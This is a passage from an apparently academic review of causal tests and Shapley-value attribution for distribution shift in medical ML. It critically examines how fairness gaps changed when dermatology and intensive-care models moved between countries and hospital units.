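Schrouff and colleagues first checked the test on their dermatology records by comparing random samples of the source data with each other. Nothing had changed, so about 5% of the tests should have given false positives. With 10,000 records to estimate the weights and 1,000 for the comparison, the false positive rate was between 2% and 8.5% for the skin conditions and between 2% and 7% for the images. It varied more when they used fewer records to estimate the weights.

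These rates seem to describe single weighted tests, not the final p-value that combines 100 of them. The difference matters because all the bootstrap samples come from the same records, so the 100 results are not independent evidence. An ordinary t-test would treat them as independent, and a chance difference of one standard error would look like a difference of ten. Most of the reported tests found no significant change, which suggests that the researchers' software does not make this error, but they don't describe the method in enough detail to be sure. Anyone who reimplements the method should check it on random splits.

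Next, they created a known shift by discarding some younger acne patients, which raised the average age of the acne cases by about 10 years. The test correctly detected a change in age and in the prevalence of conditions for a given age and sex, most strongly for acne. It detected no change in sex or the images.

In the last check, Schrouff and colleagues randomly reassigned one dataset's labels among the 27 conditions. The test detected a change in 19 of the 27 conditions and none in age or sex. It also found no change in the images given the labels. They count this as correct because the images were unaltered, but it is a miss by the test's own definition. After the reassignment, photographs labelled "eczema" show a random mixture of conditions, so P(X | Y, A) has changed and the test should have found an arrow from S to X.

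### Why a negative result says little

A significant result is evidence that a mechanism differs, provided the graph is right. A nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the mechanism is the same, because the sample may be too small to detect a difference. In the worked example with more disease in the old, a single weighted test would detect the change about 64% of the time with 1,000 patients per site and 11% of the time with 100. If disease were one of 27 conditions tested, the Bonferroni correction would reduce the chance of detection to about 21% even with 1,000 patients per site. Schrouff and colleagues therefore say that the method can be used to flag potential problems in the data but not to certify that a feature is stable.

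Opposite changes in two groups can also cancel out. If prevalence at site 1 were zero in the young and 0.4 in the old, the balanced figure would be 0.20, the same as at site 0. The test would miss the changes, even with a million records. This is a serious weakness in research on fairness, where such changes are among the most damaging. An analyst can avoid it by running the test separately within each group, though each test then has fewer records.

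A comparison of means can also miss changes in spread, such as the noisier temperature readings in the flu simulation. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* uses a more general test based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of dependence between two variables that is zero only if they are independent. To allow for a third variable, the method subtracts what that variable predicts about each of the other two and measures the dependence between the remainders. The guarantee for this step assumes that the remainders are independent of the third variable. The remainder for S violates this assumption if the probabilities of S's two values depend on the third variable, as they do whenever the two sites' parents need balancing.

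General tests can also have low power. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, simulated data with ten features in which the outcome changed only for people with extreme values of one feature. A kernel test of conditional independence, related to the Hilbert–Schmidt criterion, detected the change in 26% of the datasets, and another kernel method detected it in 6%. Their own test, which looks for a subgroup with worse predictions, detected the change in 56%.

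### Wrong graphs and hidden causes

The graph determines which variables the analyst balances, so a mistake in it can produce a false arrow. If the analyst in the worked example had left out the arrow from age to disease, they would have compared the raw rates of 0.15 and 0.25 and concluded that there was a label shift when there was none.

Reversing an arrow can make a simple shift look compound. In the earlier example of a visible sign of disease, only prevalence changes, from 10% to 30%, so the correct graph (disease → sign) has one new arrow, from S to the disease. An analyst who drew the sign as the cause would find that the sign had become more common, rising from 17% to 31% of people, and that the risk of disease among people with the sign had also risen. The test would indicate both a covariate shift and a label shift, and the analyst might reject a method that suits the actual change.

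Hidden common causes are harder to deal with, because balancing can create a false difference between settings. Suppose half the patients in each of two intensive care units are severely ill, but the records do not include severity. In both units, 60% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones have a long stay, whether or not they receive a certain treatment. The first unit treats all its severe patients and nobody else, while the second treats 90% of its patients regardless of severity. In both units, 40% of patients have a long stay. An analyst who balances the units on treatment, weighting patients so that 70% in each unit are treated, gets long-stay rates of 48% in the first and 40% in the second, and wrongly concludes that the units differ in how outcomes arise. Treatment is a common effect of the unit and severity, so conditioning on it associates the unit with severity, and therefore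 with length of stay.

Schrouff and colleagues' intensive care data have this kind of gap, because the records given to the model omitted the reason for admission, which the researchers describe as a main driver of all the variables. An arrow from S in that graph may therefore mean that the units admit people for different reasons, rather than that they treat or record similar patients differently. Even when the graph is correct, recorded variables are often stand-ins for the ones of interest, so the underlying mechanism may change while the records stay stable.

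### Measuring how much each change contributed

A statistically significant change can have almost no effect on a classifier, for example if it is in a feature the classifier barely uses. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for patients in general and 53% for those with heart failure. The researchers found that the average of nearly every variable differed significantly between the two populations, which did little to explain the lower accuracy.

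Attribution methods divide the drop in performance among the changes. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) attributed a change in the data to separate causal mechanisms but did not consider its effect on any model. Zhang, Singh and colleagues adapted the idea to performance in *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022). They imagine populations in which some mechanisms have their target form and the rest have their source form, and calculate how well the model would perform in each.

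Changing one mechanism at a time is not enough, as the earlier example with two patient groups shows. A rise in prevalence in group b alone caused an accuracy gap of 0.03, and a worse measuring device alone caused a gap of 0.04. When both happened, the gap was 0.13, more than their sum of 0.07. The worse device makes the classifier miss an extra 20% of sick people, which lowers accuracy by 4 points when a fifth of the group is sick and by 10 points when half is.

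The order of the changes therefore affects the blame each one gets. If prevalence changes first, it adds 0.03 and the device adds 0.10. If the device changes first, it adds 0.04 and prevalence adds 0.09. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, averages over all possible orders:

- prevalence: (0.03 + 0.09)/2 = 0.06
- measurement: (0.10 + 0.04)/2 = 0.07

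For n mechanisms, the share of mechanism i is

φ_i = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [value(C with i) − value(C)],

where C runs over every set of mechanisms that excludes i, and value(C) is the change in performance when only the mechanisms in C have changed. The shares always add up to the total change. A mechanism that has not changed gets zero, and so does one whose change never affects the model's performance. A share is negative if the change improved performance on balance.

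Nobody has records from these imaginary populations, so Zhang and colleagues reweight the source records to resemble them. The weight for each changed mechanism is the ratio P(U | pa(U), S=1) / P(U | pa(U), S=0), which they estimate with classifiers that distinguish source records from target records. The method requires every variable in the graph to be recorded and values found in the target to also occur in the source. The number of imaginary populations doubles with each added mechanism, reaching 1,024 for ten, so larger graphs need approximations.

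The shares also depend on the graph. Zhang and colleagues give two simple linear systems, one in which X causes Y and one in which Y causes X. In both, changing the average of the cause raises the error of the same model by the same amount. The increase should be attributed to the mechanism of X in the first system and to that of Y in the second, so the size of the error alone is not enough to identify which mechanism changed. When they deliberately used a reversed graph on simulated data, the method attributed the increase partly to each mechanism.

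In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at four hospitals in the American Midwest and applied it to four in the South, using only 250 target records. Such models had lost little performance in earlier work, so the researchers removed some older patients from the source data to create an extra shift. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the change in age. After the researchers added more older patients to the source data and retrained the model, the performance drop shrank by 36.6%. This is good evidence that the method can point to a useful remedy, but it cannot confirm the 29.5% figure, because nobody knows how much the other differences between the hospitals contributed.

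### Attribution without a full causal graph

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate only two changes, one in P(X) and one in P(Y | X). They point out that P(Y | X) can only be compared for kinds of people who occur in both settings. They therefore define a shared population in which the frequency of each x is proportional to

p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)],

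where p and q are its frequencies in the source and the target. Values that are rare in either setting are also rare in the shared population.

The two-site example shows how this works if we treat the numbers as error rates. Suppose a classifier is wrong for 10% of young patients at both sites, for 30% of old patients at site 0 and for 40% at site 1. Its overall error rises from 15% to 32.5%. The shared population is half young and half old, and the method moves from one site to the other in three steps:

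| Step | Error before | Error after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 0's age mix to the shared mix | 15% | 20% | 5 points |
| Site 0's errors at each age to site 1's | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| The shared mix to site 1's age mix | 25% | 32.5% | 7.5 points |

The change in age mix accounts for 12.5 points and the change in P(Y | X) for 5. Shapley values give the same division here, though the two methods usually differ.

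Each step suggests a different remedy. If the first is large, the target has more of the cases that were already difficult, and reweighting the source records may help. If the second is large, new labels or additional features may help. If the third is large, it may help to collect more data on people who were rare in the source. Cai and colleagues apply the method to a model that predicts employment. The model was trained in West Virginia and was 70% accurate there, but 61% accurate in Maryland.

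In a diagnostic task, P(X) and P(Y | X) do not correspond to separate mechanisms, because a rise in prevalence changes both. The method can also use other variables in place of X, and using Y itself would better suit a suspected change in prevalence.

Feng and colleagues add estimates for individual variables, with confidence intervals, and their method does not require the full causal graph. In the hospital readmission example, they found that the drop in accuracy was mainly due to a change in patients' features, especially two diagnoses related to drug use and mental health. Clinicians found this plausible, because more than 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients had reported using drugs or other substances. In a second example, a model for predicting public health insurance coverage was 84% accurate in Nebraska and 66% accurate in Louisiana. The main reason for the difference was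 a change in P(Y | X), and income was the most important variable.

SHIFT, a method by Singh, Xia and colleagues, looks for subgroups whose accuracy has fallen much more than the average suggests. The user sets the minimum subgroup size and loss that matter. SHIFT first tests whether any such subgroup exists, then whether a change in a few variables could explain its loss. When the researchers moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to one serving mostly disadvantaged patients, accuracy fell by 6.1% overall but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the second hospital's data. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as a possible explanation, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this variable from their records differently. After they corrected the variable, the change in features no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup.

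SHIFT's second stage has a form of the weakness discussed earlier. It lists a variable as a possible explanation when the test fails to reject it, so a small dataset can produce a long list. The list probably includes the true explanation if it was tested, but someone still has to investigate each entry, as the researchers did with the emergency visits.

Singh, Xia and colleagues also studied insurance predictions in Nebraska and Louisiana, and their method pointed to demographic variables instead of income. The two findings may not conflict, because Feng and colleagues treated age, sex and race as background variables, which their method does not rank.

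Several later papers extend attribution to other kinds of data and faults. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) combines reweighting with predictions from a regression model and provides confidence intervals for Shapley values, but its causal interpretation assumes no hidden common causes. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* covers faults in the software as well as changes in the world.

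This 2025 paper describes how a team can use Shapley values at each stage of a system map to trace an alert back to either an outside event or a broken processing step. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests data faults and population changes together, because a fault may do more or less damage when the population is also changing. It notes that Zhang and colleagues' approach needs a known causal graph and labelled data from both environments.

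*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. The data came from 53 patients, four imaging centres and seven annotators. The paper measures performance by how much the model's outline overlaps with the annotator's.

| Change | Attributed to annotation | Attributed to imaging |
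|---|---|---|
| New annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| New imaging centre | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

In both rows, the larger average is where it was expected. But the spread exceeds the average in every cell, so the attribution for any single move could easily be misleading. Gordaliza and colleagues call for tests on artificial data with known causes.

### Attribution of fairness gaps

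No published study appears to divide a change in a fairness gap between two environments among causal mechanisms. The closest work divides the change by group. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) moved a model that identifies chest X-rays with no sign of disease from a Californian dataset to one from Boston. A false positive here means the model calls a sick patient healthy. The difference between women's and men's false positive rates went from −0.1 to 3.2 percentage points, because the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. This shows who was harmed, but not whether the cause was a change in the images, the patients or the labels.

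Other methods explain unfairness within one population or over time, but they don't attribute it to mechanisms. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes work that uses Shapley values to divide a demographic parity gap among a model's features, and a method that divides it among causal paths from the group to the outcome. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2021) monitors differences between groups in a deployed model's predictions and explains them by feature. Explaining a difference by feature is not the same as explaining it by mechanism, because if a disease becomes more common, for instance, a feature-based method may divide the effect of that one change among many symptoms.

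Zhang and colleagues' method could in principle be extended to fairness gaps, because each imaginary population has its own gap. The table shows this extension for the earlier example, in which all three gaps were zero in the source.

| Measure | Prevalence alone | Measurement alone | Both | Prevalence's share | Measurement's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
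| Equalized odds gap | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | −0.03 |

The same two changes get very different shares depending on the measure. The negative share arises because the worse device opens a small demographic parity gap when it is the only change, but narrows the large gap caused by higher prevalence. This is partly because the gap is calculated without regard to which group has the higher rate. If we instead subtract group a's positive rate from group b's and keep the sign, the shares are 0.18 for prevalence and −0.07 for measurement. Signed differences also let an analyst attribute each group's rate separately and subtract the results.

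A gap between groups needs its own attribution, separate from that of average performance. In the intensive care test, the change in age explained 29.5% of the increase in error. If the groups of interest were narrow age bands, the same change would explain almost none of any gap between them, because a change in the mix of groups does not affect results within each group.

The main practical obstacle is likely to be having too few labelled records from the target setting. Zhang and colleagues used 250, and a group that made up a tenth of those patients would have about 25. If a fifth of them had the outcome, the group's true positive rate in the target setting would be estimated from five people.

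## Two medical case studies of fairness that did not carry over

In 2022, Schrouff and colleagues published two medical case studies with enough labelled target records to measure fairness gaps after moving a model and to test what had changed. One is about the model that identifies skin conditions from photographs, and the other is about a model that predicts which intensive care patients will have a long stay.

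### Skin conditions in the United States and Colombia

The source records came from adults at 17 sites of the American teledermatology service. The researchers trained the skin model on 12,024 cases, adjusted its settings on 1,925 and tested it on 1,924. The model used one to six photographs per case, along with the patient's age and sex, to rank 26 common conditions and an "other" category. The main measure was top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct condition was among the model's top three answers.

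On the American test cases, top-3 accuracy was 88.5%. It was lowest for patients aged 65 and over (87.8%) and highest for those aged 45 to 64 (88.9%), a gap of 1.05 percentage points. Ten copies of the model, trained from different random starting points, showed no significant difference between groups. Schrouff and colleagues say that doing nothing about fairness might have seemed reasonable. They then applied the model to 1,843 teledermatology cases from Colombia, where the age gap was 12.86 points.

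Chance may explain some of the increase. The American test set had only 194 patients aged 65 and over, so the difference between them and the 45-to-64 group has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the true source gap could have been as large as 6 points. But a rise of nearly 12 points is probably too large for chance alone, and a much bigger dataset, described below, showed a similar pattern.

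The earlier graph included age and sex, the condition, and photographs. The researchers added medical history as a cause of the condition and other symptoms, such as itching, as an effect.

The tests supported arrows from the environment to age, skin condition and the photographs in this graph. The Colombian data included 544 children and the American data none, and even without the children, the median age was 44 in the Colombian data and 40 in the American data. The proportions of women and men were similar. After the researchers balanced the two countries on age and sex, three of the 27 categories of skin condition still differed significantly in frequency. The photographs also differed between the countries for patients of the same age and sex with the same condition.

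An earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining fairness across distribution shift* (2022), also reported a label shift, but reported that eight conditions, rather than three, differed in frequency between the settings. It used overlap weights, which give the most influence to the kinds of patients who are common in both settings.

The change in age mix is a demographic shift, so it cannot explain the age gap. The remaining possible causes are the conditions and the photographs. In the earlier version, the researchers looked for the source of the gap by splitting the conditions according to their test results.

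| Conditions | Age gap in the US | Age gap in Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| 17 with no significant change in frequency or appearance | 4.1 points | 8.6 points |
| 10 with a significant change | 1.1 points | 10.0 points |

The gap grew by 8.9 points for the ten conditions that had changed and by 4.5 points for the others, so the researchers describe the ten as potential strong drivers of the unfairness. Developers can use this result to decide which diagnoses to investigate first. However, some of the 17 apparently stable conditions may have changed too, because the test is less likely to detect a change in a rare condition. Those 17 supplied only 412 of the American test cases, or about 24 each, compared with about 150 each for the other ten.

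For skin type, unlike age, the largest gap in top-3 accuracy between groups was similar in the two countries, at 6 points in the United States and 5.5 points in Colombia. Fairness therefore transferred almost perfectly by the definition used here, although the model was more accurate for some skin types than others in both countries. The group with the darkest skin had only 53 American and 131 Colombian cases, and its results varied widely between copies of the model.

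### Skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand

The second target consisted of 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table gives top-3 accuracy by age.

| Age | United States | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 68.4% |
| 65 and over | 87.8% | 66.2% |
| All | 88.5% | 70.9% |

The model did almost as well for the youngest patients as it had in the United States, but its accuracy for the oldest fell by more than 21 points. The age gap rose from 1.05 to 21.32 points. The clinics' patients were also much older, with a median age of 58. With the American age mix and the same accuracy at each age, overall accuracy would have been about 76% instead of 71%. The older age mix therefore lowered overall accuracy but did not widen the age gap.

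The tests again pointed to a compound shift. In the earlier version, 24 of the 27 conditions differed in frequency among patients of the same age and sex. Skin cancers such as melanoma were more common than in the American data, while eczema and psoriasis were less common. The photographs differed on 22 of the 27 scores used to summarise them. The number of photographs per case also differed. Among older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a common harmless growth, the median was three in the United States and two in the target.

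Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of significant results. A simple classifier given only a patient's age, sex and condition identified which dataset the case came from 89% of the time, so the two datasets had few comparable patients. The researchers also drew an arrow from the environment to medical history because the target data lacked medical histories. But the missing records show only that the clinics shared less information, not that their patients had different histories. If the histories did differ, that could account for some of the difference in conditions.

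Results for single conditions help narrow down the cause of the gap. For ordinary moles, accuracy fell with age in both settings, and the gap between age groups grew from 24 to 39 points. For seborrhoeic keratosis, the gap grew from 4 to 32 points, but in the target the model did better on older patients. If only the prevalence of each condition had changed, accuracy for a given condition and age would have stayed the same. Something else must have changed, such as the photographs, the appearance of the lesions, or the way doctors assigned labels, unless the small numbers of American cases made these comparisons unreliable.

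Because the directions are opposite, the overall age gap also depends on which conditions are common at each age. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (2026) gives an example from another external dataset. Overall accuracy was highest for patients under 40, but it was substantially lower for this group when every condition counted equally. Of the group's 209 images, 159 showed moles and only 2 showed melanoma. A model can score well on such a group without being good at finding cancer in young people. Part of the Australian age gap could have a similar explanation.

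The change in the sex gap also depends on the measure. In top-3 accuracy, the gap doubled from 1.17 points in the United States to 2.33 in the clinics. In top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first answer, it shrank. The printed American top-1 figures are 53.6% for women and 55.1% for men, but 53.6% is also the overall figure, which is impossible if men did better. The overall figure agrees with the results by age, so the correct figure for women is probably about 52.8%. The gap would then have gone from 2.3 points in favour of men to 0.4 points in favour of women. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, so the data do not show whether fairness by sex improved or worsened.

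### Attempts to close the gap with more data

Schrouff and colleagues also tried joint training, which pools records from more than one setting instead of using the source alone, but it did not help. In Colombia, the age gap in top-1 accuracy was 11.49 points for the original model and 11.4 points after joint training. Comparing the 11.4 with the top-3 gap of 12.86 points would wrongly suggest an improvement. More varied records can make a model more accurate overall, but ordinary training does not require the improvement to be greatest for the worst-off groups.

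One common explanation for such gaps is that a model infers a patient's age and uses it as a shortcut to the diagnosis. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) tested this explanation on a dermatology model that performed unequally by age and found no clear pattern of shortcut learning. It suggests other possible causes that making the model ignore age would not fix, including conditions that look different in different groups, unreliable labels, and uneven data quality.

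Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, had more success with artificial photographs. They trained an image generator on labelled American photographs and unlabelled ones from the United States, Australia and Colombia. They used it to add images to the American training set, with women and men equally represented for each condition. In their hardest test, the training data contained at most 100 real samples from the less common sex. On the Australian images, the artificial photographs raised the model's sensitivity to three kinds of skin cancer by 63.5% relative to the same model without them, and made the gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller.

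The researchers had made the training data more unbalanced by discarding real cases, so the result applies most directly to groups that are very rare in the source. The result concerned sex rather than age, where Schrouff and colleagues had found the largest gaps. The method also used unlabelled images from the target, which a hospital may not have before it adopts a model. In the same experiments, standard image alterations such as colour changes improved accuracy but made the model less fair.

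Performance in dermatology has remained unequal since these studies. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025), a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found good overall performance, with an AUC of about 0.88, but accuracy was lower on darker skin and fell substantially in community clinics and on smartphone photographs.

### From general to cardiac intensive care

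The second case study used records from 2001 to 2012 from a single hospital in Boston. The source was 17,641 patients from its medical, surgical and trauma intensive care units, and the target was 10,442 patients from its two cardiac units. The model used 59,351 features from a patient's first 24 hours, including medications and laboratory values, to predict whether the patient would stay for more than three days. The researchers chose these groups because risk scores intended for all critically ill patients are known to work less well for people with heart disease.

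| Patients | Accuracy in general units | Accuracy in cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| Women | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Men | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| 18–29 | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| 30–44 | 82.8% | 84.2% |
| 45–64 | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| 65 and over | 76.6% | 77.2% |

Overall accuracy rose slightly, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would have had no reason to worry. But the sex gap grew from 1.4 to 2.7 points. This increase could easily be due to chance, because the source test set had about 1,760 patients, which gives its sex gap a margin of error of nearly 4 points. The paper's error ranges don't include this uncertainty from sampling patients. They measure only how much the copies of the model differ.

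The age gap hardly changed, at 7.4 points in the general units and 7.0 in the cardiac units, but the ranking of the age groups did. Patients aged 45 to 64 were 2.2 points ahead of the oldest group in the general units and 6 points ahead in the cardiac units. In the cardiac units they also overtook the youngest group, which had been the best served in the general units. The researchers therefore recommend looking at the results for each group as well as summary measures.

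Other measures changed less. The demographic parity gap rose from 0.002 to 0.016 for sex and from 0.050 to 0.066 for age. The equalized odds gap did not differ significantly between the two kinds of unit for either attribute.

### Testing each part of the intensive care graph

The causal graph for this task contained age and sex, earlier illnesses, treatments, laboratory values and vital signs, and length of stay. The two versions of the paper tested the same graph but made different statistical choices. Where the table gives two p-values, the first comes from overlap weights and the second from the inverse probability weights described earlier.

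| Variable | Units balanced on | Earlier version | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | nothing | differ | differ |
| Earlier illnesses (30 types) | age, sex | 8 differ | 5 differ |
| Treatments | age, sex, illnesses | differ | differ |
| Laboratory values and vital signs | age, sex, illnesses, treatments | p = 0.011 or 0.081 | p = 0.45 |
| Length of stay | age, sex, illnesses, treatments | p = 0.026 or 0.000007 | p = 0.18 |

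The first three rows are fairly secure, and they show differences that a doctor would expect. The median patient was 62 in the general units and 68 in the cardiac ones, and the share of men was 50% in the general units and 65% in the cardiac ones. Diseases of the blood vessels outside the heart were more common in the cardiac units, even among patients of the same age and sex. Patients in the two kinds of unit also received different treatments.

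The last two rows show how much a diagnosis can depend on the method. Both versions of the study covered the same hospital and patients. In the earlier version, the researchers concluded that the type of unit directly affected every variable in the graph. In the published version, they found no evidence that it directly affected laboratory values and vital signs or length of stay. The published analysis used a more flexible classifier to estimate the weights, and the researchers warn that its results varied widely between bootstrap samples, which would make the test underpowered.

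The two kinds of unit treat very different patients. A classifier given a patient's age, sex, illnesses and treatments could identify the type of unit 87% of the time. After weighting, the comparison relies heavily on the few patients who could plausibly have been in either. For example, the general units had 55 older men with a history of a solid tumour who received drugs to support their blood pressure, and the cardiac units had 16. The published p-values are therefore poor evidence that the last two mechanisms were the same.

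A significant result for length of stay would also have been hard to interpret, because the researchers did not balance the units on laboratory values or vital signs before comparing lengths of stay. If doctors keep patients longer because of an abnormal test result, a difference in test results between the units could look like a difference in how long similar patients stay. The missing reason for admission, discussed earlier, creates a similar problem for every variable in the graph except age and sex.

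### A correction that made the target less fair

The researchers considered an age gap of 7 points large enough to correct. They used post-processing, which adjusts a trained model's predictions separately for each group without retraining the model. They fitted one adjustment for demographic parity and another for equalized odds, using only patients from the general units, and applied both unchanged to the cardiac units.

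In the general units, each adjustment reduced the gap it targeted to about 0.00001. The adjustment for equalized odds also reduced the age gap in accuracy from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment increased the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap from 7 to 11.4 points. The demographic parity gap there was 0.078 with the adjustment for demographic parity and 0.066 without it, a difference within the variation between copies of the model.

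An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in the general units a model flags 60% of the older patients who will have a long stay and 65% of the younger ones. The hospital lowers the threshold for older patients, so the model flags another 5% of them and the gap closes. In the cardiac units, the original model flags 65% of the older long-stay patients and 60% of the younger ones, so the gap is reversed. If 10% of the older long-stay patients there have scores between the old threshold and the new one, the lower threshold raises their rate to 75% and widens the gap from 5 points to 15.

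An unchanged gap is thus no sign that a correction will carry over, because the correction depends on how the model's scores are distributed among patients of the same age and outcome. In the intensive care graph, the environment affects earlier illnesses and treatments, and the model uses both as inputs. These effects alone break the condition for equalized odds, V ⟂ S | Y, A, even if the environment has no direct effect on laboratory values or length of stay, so this argument does not depend on the uncertain results in the last two rows of the table.

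But no one could have predicted from the graph how badly the correction would fail. The condition did not hold for the original model either, yet its equalized odds gap hardly changed.

The copies of the model also differed more from each other in the cardiac units after the correction. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that this may be underspecification, in which models that perform equally well in the source have learned different rules that give different predictions in a new setting. A hospital that tested only one copy could get an unusually good or bad one without knowing it.

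*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, found similar problems with fairness corrections in medical imaging. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, chest X-ray models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on data from elsewhere.

### How secure the causal explanation is

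The large age gaps in the two dermatology targets and the failed correction in the cardiac units show that fairness in the source does not guarantee fairness in the target. The measured gaps do not depend on any causal graph. Attributing these results to particular arrows is less certain, because the researchers assumed the graphs and tested only which arrows from S to add.

In dermatology, even the direction of the main arrow is uncertain. Ktena and colleagues report that several experts labeled their skin data, each listing up to three likely conditions with a level of confidence. If the experts relied mainly on the photographs, the task was causal. Schrouff and colleagues treated it as anti-causal because they considered the experts' labels a good approximation of the underlying disease. In the Australian and New Zealand data, biopsies had confirmed some of the labels, so a single dataset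 may contain both kinds of task.

A reversed arrow can make a single change look like two, as in the earlier example of a visible sign. If doctors in one country were simply quicker to diagnose eczema, the test would wrongly indicate that the photographs had changed too. The results would still show that something had changed besides the age mix, but not whether it was the photographs, the labels or both.

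The larger gaps also do not prove that a better model was possible, for the reasons Pfohl and colleagues give. Older patients at a skin cancer clinic may have lesions that are harder to tell apart. Comparing the transferred model with one trained on the clinic's own records would help to show whether the gaps come from harder cases or from a model that fits the clinic poorly.

Neither case isolates the effect of time. The move to Colombia changed the country, the patients and the way people collected the data at once, and the intensive care study compared different units over the same years. A hospital cannot infer from either case how quickly a model becomes unfair when it stays in one place.

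### The researchers' proposed remedies

Schrouff and colleagues doubt that an algorithm alone can solve the problem. The feature-selection method of Singh and colleagues found no usable inputs for the intensive care task, and selecting individual pixels from a photograph makes little sense. Cropping each skin image to the lesion would remove some irrelevant background, but someone would have to outline the lesion in every training image, and a change in lighting would still affect the cropped image. A separate model can be adapted to each site with a few labelled records, but someone then has to maintain all the models.

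The researchers therefore propose changes at every stage of development. When choosing a problem, developers can prefer tasks in which an unfair error would do less harm, or in which clinical rules would limit the harm. They can also change the outcome the tool predicts. A tool that outlines a lesion for a doctor to examine may be safer than one that names the disease, because the doctor still makes the diagnosis. This would make unfairness less harmful but might not reduce it, since the tool could still outline lesions less accurately on some patients.

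Their next proposal is to collect data early from the places where a model is likely to be used. Their results support this proposal best, because even the fairly small Colombian dataset was enough to reveal the age gap and narrow the search to ten conditions. With labelled records, developers can also check whether a method's assumptions hold before relying on it.

The researchers suggest designing some features by hand during development so that they reflect a patient's health rather than local recording habits. Earlier work had made predictions from health records more robust in this way but had not measured fairness. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* (2026) has a related aim and combines artificial records with features chosen for their stable causal relationship to the outcome.

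Before using a model in care, a hospital can run a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions for real patients but doctors do not act on them. The hospital can compare the predictions with outcomes in each group and, if necessary, retrain the model on local records. The failed correction in the cardiac units is a strong argument for such a trial, because the correction looked almost perfect on the patients the researchers had used to fit it. Schrouff and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring the model's fairness, as well as its accuracy, once it is in use.

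## The same model in other hospitals, regions and states

Schrouff and colleagues measured three moves, including the one from the United States to Colombia that widened a gap between age groups by nearly 12 points. Studies with more sites can show how common such changes are, but few medical researchers look for them. The scoping review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2026) found that studies of clinical AI rarely made equity a primary concern. It notes that unless researchers report results by group, nobody knows whether a system performs equally well for everyone.

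Studies from 2025 and 2026 that did report results by group disagree. The largest gap comes from *Transferring healthcare risk prediction models between Medicaid populations* (2026), which applied risk models to Virginia members of Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It measured the largest difference between any two racial or ethnic groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate. This difference was 0.897 for a logistic regression model built without Virginia data, which found fewer than 5% of cases among members recorded as "Other". The difference was between 0.132 and 0.157 for four models adapted to Virginia. Those models were also of different types, so adaptation may not explain the whole improvement.

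Other models had fewer fairness problems when moved to new sites. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* (2026) tested a model that detects weak hearts from chest scans on 8,110 cases from a second institution. The differences by sex, age and race followed much the same pattern as at the first. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), models for lung cancer showed no significant gap by race or sex in an external dataset, but their sensitivity for one outcome was 96% at one centre and 63% at another. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* (2025) concluded that models for transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis, a heart disease, carried a low risk of harm from algorithmic bias in one health system. The disease was about five times as common in that system's Black patients as in its other patients, so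 an accurate model would have a demographic parity gap.

Studies that looked for causes examined only part of the problem. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (2025) moved a model that predicts prolonged opioid use to data from the Veterans Health Administration. Retraining raised its AUC, but disparities persisted for Hispanic patients and two other groups. The analysis covered changes in outcomes but not in features. *Ensemble learning to enhance accurate identification of patients with glaucoma* (2025) moved a model between two universities and used a statistical test to show that their data differed, but such a test cannot show which difference mattered. Black patients made up 21% of glaucoma patients at the first university and under 3% at the second, so there were also few from whom to estimate a gap at the second.

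### Gaps that come from small groups

The Virginia test set had only 53 Native American members. The published rates are consistent with 15 members who had the outcome and 38 who did not. The model that used no Virginia data flagged 13 of the 15, but also 35 of the 38. A model trained only on Virginia data flagged 3 of the 15, a true positive rate of 20%, with a confidence interval of about 4% to 48%.

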